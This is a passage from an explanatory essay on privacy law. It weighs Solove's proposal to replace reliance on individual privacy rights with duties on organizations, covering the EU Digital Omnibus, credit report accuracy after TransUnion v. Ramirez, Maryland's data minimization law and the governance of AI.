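Blocking a chatbot's answer may be a better remedy for an accusation than for private facts, since most of the harm from an accusation comes from other people reading it. But a filter has to catch every way of asking the question. Enforcement against chatbot companies is also uncertain. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI EUR 15 million in 2024, in a case that was not about correction, and a court later overturned the decision, according to Xu and colleagues.

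### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). This would have affected every right in the GDPR, since those rights cover only personal data. The Council rejected the change but would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards.

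*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council would also let companies rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, while keeping people's right to object. Solove already considered legitimate interests the most plausible, though not assured, legal basis for AI training under the current GDPR. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate, so the current GDPR rules still apply.

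If the Council's version became law, Europeans who did not want their data used for training would depend heavily on the right to object. They would need to object before training, because a later objection might keep their data out of the next model but would not remove its influence from the existing one. They would also need to know which companies planned to use their data, but developers gather much of it from websites without contacting the people concerned.

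Workers' organizations object to the package for another reason. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests under the GDPR to defend their rights as workers. This counts against Solove's statement that one person's access to their records has "no larger societal impact". Drivers on the same app can compare the data they receive and look for patterns in how the company treats them. Consumers rarely have such an obvious group to share their results with.

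## Duties on organizations in place of reliance on individuals

Solove would keep individual privacy rights but stop relying on them. In the last part of *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, he asks what each right is meant to achieve, then looks for duties on organizations that would achieve it for people who never make a request.

| Right | Goal | Duties that need no request |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Informed choices and accountable organizations | Stay within legal limits on data use; highlight any departure from standard privacy terms; publish a detailed statement for regulators and experts |
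| Access | Learning what an organization holds, checking it and using it | Keep records accurate and complete; give people their most useful records, such as medical ones, automatically |
| Portability | Competition between companies over privacy | Meet minimum privacy standards, so that careless companies cannot undercut careful ones |
| Correction | Accurate records and sound decisions | Check records for anomalies; undergo accuracy audits; answer to a regulator for the results |
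| Deletion | No profit from improperly collected data, and no needless storage | Destroy improperly collected data; delete other data once it is no longer needed |
| Right to be forgotten | Obscurity and second chances | Assess privacy risks before putting public records online; stop reporting old information after a fixed time; let more people sue under pseudonyms |
| Objection or opt-out | Control over data and an end to objectionable uses | Use data only in ways people would expect, and be able to prove that reasonable steps were taken to ensure this |

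Some of these duties are much closer to workable law than others. A fixed time limit is easy to write into a statute, but a rule against unexpected uses requires somebody to establish what people expect. Expectations also change. People who get used to an app tracking them may come to expect it, and the rule would then protect them less. Solove puts the burden of proof on the organization but does not explain how a regulator should judge the proof.

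For access, Solove cites a study in which doctors shared their notes with patients automatically. Almost all the patients were enthusiastic, and nearly 80 percent said reading the notes helped them take their medication more regularly and follow their doctors' advice. About three-quarters of the doctors said none of the problems they had feared occurred, and no doctor stopped sharing notes when the study ended. Patients' accounts of their own behavior are weak evidence of better health, but the study suggests that automatic access is practical and that patients value it.

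### Correcting credit reports

Credit reports are a good test of Solove's approach because American law already includes a right to correct them and a duty to keep them accurate. In 2013 the FTC reported that about 5 percent of consumers had an error on a credit report serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. If 200 million Americans have credit files, about 10 million people would each have to discover and dispute an error.

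Solove explains that credit bureaus have little reason to find these errors themselves, because they can tolerate far more of them than the people in their files can. A wrong entry can keep someone from getting a loan or a job, but the bureau loses almost nothing, because the lender probably never learns of the mistake and lends to somebody else.

The Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned an especially careless process. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold a service that warned businesses if a customer might be on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, and it wrongly flagged more than 8,000 people, including Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer mentioned earlier.

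Comparing dates of birth as well as names would have prevented most of these errors. If adults' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, two people who share a name have about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a full date of birth. Among 8,000 false matches on name, we would therefore expect only about 0.4 to match on date too. The benefit would have been smaller wherever the government's list gave no date of birth, but the check would have protected people who did not know that TransUnion had flagged them.

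The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The Supreme Court accepted that TransUnion had violated the act, but it allowed only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case to sue for damages over false alerts in their files, because only their reports had gone to a third party. No business had yet seen the alerts about the other 6,332, and the Court held that having a false alert in an unseen file was not the "concrete injury" a plaintiff needs in federal court. Solove and the legal scholar Danielle Citron criticized the decision in *Standing and Privacy Harms*.

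The case supports Solove's view that people cannot police their own records, but it also complicates his case for structural duties, because the accuracy requirement that TransUnion violated is one. Solove answers that this duty is too vague and that its enforcement depends too much on individuals. Courts had also weakened it before *Ramirez*. In *Sarver v. Experian*, a court held that bureaus need not examine reports for "anomalous information" because they process too much data each day. Solove points out that bureaus advertise their ability to spot anomalies when they sell credit monitoring to consumers.

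Solove would therefore have the law specify procedures. Credit bureaus would have to check for anomalies, such as one account marked as bankrupt when the person is paying every other debt on time. Audits would then measure how many errors the checks miss. If an auditor verified 1,000 randomly chosen files and found serious errors in 5 percent, the true rate would probably lie between 3.6 and 6.4 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). A regulator could set a maximum error rate and fine a bureau whose audits clearly exceeded it.

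An auditor would still need help from individuals, because often only the person named in a record knows whether a debt is theirs. The FTC's study relied on about 1,000 consumers who reviewed their reports. But an audit needs this help from only a small sample, and everyone in the database can benefit. The right to correction would still be necessary for plausible errors that an anomaly check would probably miss, such as an ordinary-looking debt that belongs to someone else.

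### Duties already in force

Some American privacy laws already protect people without requiring them to act. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally stops credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies after ten years, and lawsuits, judgments and some criminal records after seven. Bureaus may keep the information but must leave it out of most reports, so someone with a 12-year-old bankruptcy benefits even without knowing the rule exists. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act likewise bars employers, with limited exceptions, from obtaining genetic information about workers and applicants.

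Both rules are fairly easy to apply because they depend on a date or a type of data. Data minimization is harder to apply because someone has to judge which data an organization needs. Solove admits that it is difficult to police and says many laws include the principle without a practical way to enforce it.

Maryland has tried to make the principle stricter. Many state laws limit collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company can loosen the limit by listing more purposes in its privacy notice. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 instead limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the person requested. A weather app could collect someone's location to show a local forecast, but its developer would struggle to justify collecting their contacts. Companies may collect sensitive data only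 when it is strictly necessary for that product or service, and they may not sell it.

The act took effect on October 1, 2025, and covers data processing from April 1, 2026. The state attorney general enforces it and, until April 2027, can give a company at least 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. Eight months is too short to show whether companies now collect less. The act also still lets a company ask people to consent to new uses of data it already has.

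### Solove's proposals for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove calls for the law to analyze harm and risk instead of relying on individual control. An organization's duties would then grow stricter as its use of data became more dangerous. A shop that used purchase records to restock its shelves would face few restrictions, while one that used them to identify pregnant customers would face many. This could avoid the problem with sensitive data that Solove describes in his essay on inference, because a regulator can examine how a company uses data without first classifying it.

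Solove also warns in the 2025 article that a successful AI product can be so profitable that companies take risks regulators cannot control. In 2023 he endorsed the legal scholar Lauren Scholz's proposal to make companies give up their profits from privacy violations. That would not deter companies by itself, because they would keep the profits from violations that regulators miss. To make violations unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed the profit divided by the chance of being caught. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the profit.

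Solove gave a longer list of duties in *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*, a June 2026 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) lists strict data minimization, fiduciary duties, liability for negligent or reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm, and review of technologies by several stakeholder groups. Solove wants the law to hold companies accountable for what they do with data, much as it does food and drug companies.

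A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act in the interests of the person who relies on them. In a June 2026 post for TeachPrivacy, Solove links his call for fiduciary duties on AI companies to an article about patients who give their medical records to chatbots. HIPAA does not cover most chatbot companies, so it does not limit what they do with records that patients upload. Here, the right of access helps patients move their data from a hospital with strict duties to a company with far fewer. A fiduciary duty on the company could protect the data after the move.

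The same post describes a study by the law professor Theodore Christakis, who compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Every major provider trained on consumers' chats by default, and all reserved the right to let staff or contractors read them. Christakis found that users could not easily tell who might see their conversations, though he did not find widespread abuse. A fiduciary duty would not necessarily forbid these practices. Courts would have to decide whether training on a patient's questions is disloyal to the patient, and a company that earns money from advertising would have a strong reason to argue that it is not.

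Liability for negligent design would apply after something had gone wrong. American judges sometimes define negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Comparing birth dates would have cost TransUnion little, while someone labeled a terrorist can lose a job or be denied a loan, so leaving out the check looks careless even if such losses were uncommon. But the test works only if courts recognize the loss, and in *Ramirez* the Supreme Court found no concrete injury to most of the people flagged.

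Outside review might work as it does for drugs. Drug companies run many of their own trials, but a regulator must accept the results before they can sell the product. Privacy is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of privacy harm comparable to a change in blood pressure. Solove replies that this difficulty does not justify an exemption. In *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026), he complains that the law treats AI as a special case and lets it escape rules that apply to other activities.

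### Whether organizations would comply

Many structural duties require a company to assess itself, so Waldman's criticism of internal compliance programs applies to these duties too. A company can complete a risk assessment, file it and change nothing. In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman criticizes individual rights for letting technology companies define the law's practical reach, but vague duties give them the same opportunity, because a company can decide which risks are "reasonable" just as it can design its own opt-out form.

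The best way to keep these duties from becoming paperwork is to give someone outside the company the power to check its work and impose consequences. Solove's accuracy audits do this, and his proposal for stakeholder review could too if reviewers were able to block or change a product. If they could only comment, their review would probably become more paperwork.

General-purpose AI is harder to review because its developer cannot list every use in advance. A reviewer can ask what could go wrong when a bank uses a credit-scoring system, but a chatbot may draft a letter for one person and infer another person's illness from their messages. In the TeachPrivacy post, Solove recommends an article by Alicia Solow-Niederman, who argues that AI governance focuses too much on developers and too little on what happens after deployment. Her argument suggests dividing the duties, with developers testing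 the model and organizations that use it assessing each risky use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

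The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 under the act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. There is therefore little or no record by which to judge the rules closest to Solove's proposals. The act also lets many providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so Waldman's criticism may apply to it too.

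The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Solove quotes, raises another objection. He says privacy specialists lack the expertise to make policy "outside their swimlanes" and will make avoidable mistakes. This objection is stronger against a privacy agency that judges hiring or medical algorithms than against one that checks how long a company keeps data. Solove thinks properly designed privacy law could go a long way toward solving AI's privacy problems, and says lawmakers can set standards for algorithmic decisions without writing the algorithms.

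### Whether duties still need rights

Margot Kaminski, who wrote *The Right to Contest AI* with Urban, considers individual rights insufficient but necessary. She defends them partly on grounds of dignity, arguing that a person should be able to question what an organization does to them even if its average results are good. A regulator can use an accuracy audit to confirm that a bureau has an acceptable error rate, but the audit doesn't help someone whose own report is wrong.

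Kaminski also values rights as part of governance. She argues that the institutions that interpret and enforce a law may matter as much as whether the law sets procedures or outright limits. In the EU, an individual's claim can reach the Court of Justice, which interprets data protection law in light of a fundamental right. *Google Spain* and *SCHUFA* both began with one person's complaint and changed the law for the whole EU. This weakens Solove's contrast between privacy rights and constitutional ones. Kaminski notes that the AI Act, by comparison, gives individuals no right to sue under it and leaves much of the detail to standards organizations.

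Her third reason concerns free speech. American companies can challenge limits on their use of information under the First Amendment, and a law is easier to defend if it protects identifiable people's interests. Structural duties are also vulnerable to such challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking California from requiring online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions about the harmfulness of speech, so the ruling does not threaten every privacy assessment. An audit of credit files, for example, only involves checking whether the facts are correct.

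Waldman takes nearly the opposite view from Kaminski. He argues that rights lead people to see privacy as their own responsibility instead of a duty companies owe them, and that past attempts to solve structural problems with individual rights have crowded out necessary reforms. The history of the Fair Information Practice Principles partly supports him, since legislators kept notice and access but dropped many limits on organizations. Solove observes in his *Wall Street Journal* essay that Americans once considered a right to delete a nonstarter, yet it is now an uncontroversial part of every state consumer privacy law. Companies may accept this right because few people use it.

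Other evidence suggests that rights do not always crowd out duties. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has contained both since 1970, and Maryland put its collection limits in the same statute as rights to access, correct and delete data. In California, the CCPA's deletion right proved nearly useless against data brokers, which gave legislators a reason to add duties through the Delete Act.

Solove's own proposals also rely on individuals for more than occasional corrections. His January 2026 draft is titled *Enforcing Privacy Law: Why Private Litigation Is Essential*. Private lawsuits can expose violations that a regulator has missed or chosen not to pursue, and one successful class action can compensate thousands of people who took no action themselves. But after *Ramirez*, a federal court will not award damages to people who can show only that a company broke its duty. Legislators who want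 structural duties to work will therefore also need regulators with the money and authority to enforce them.
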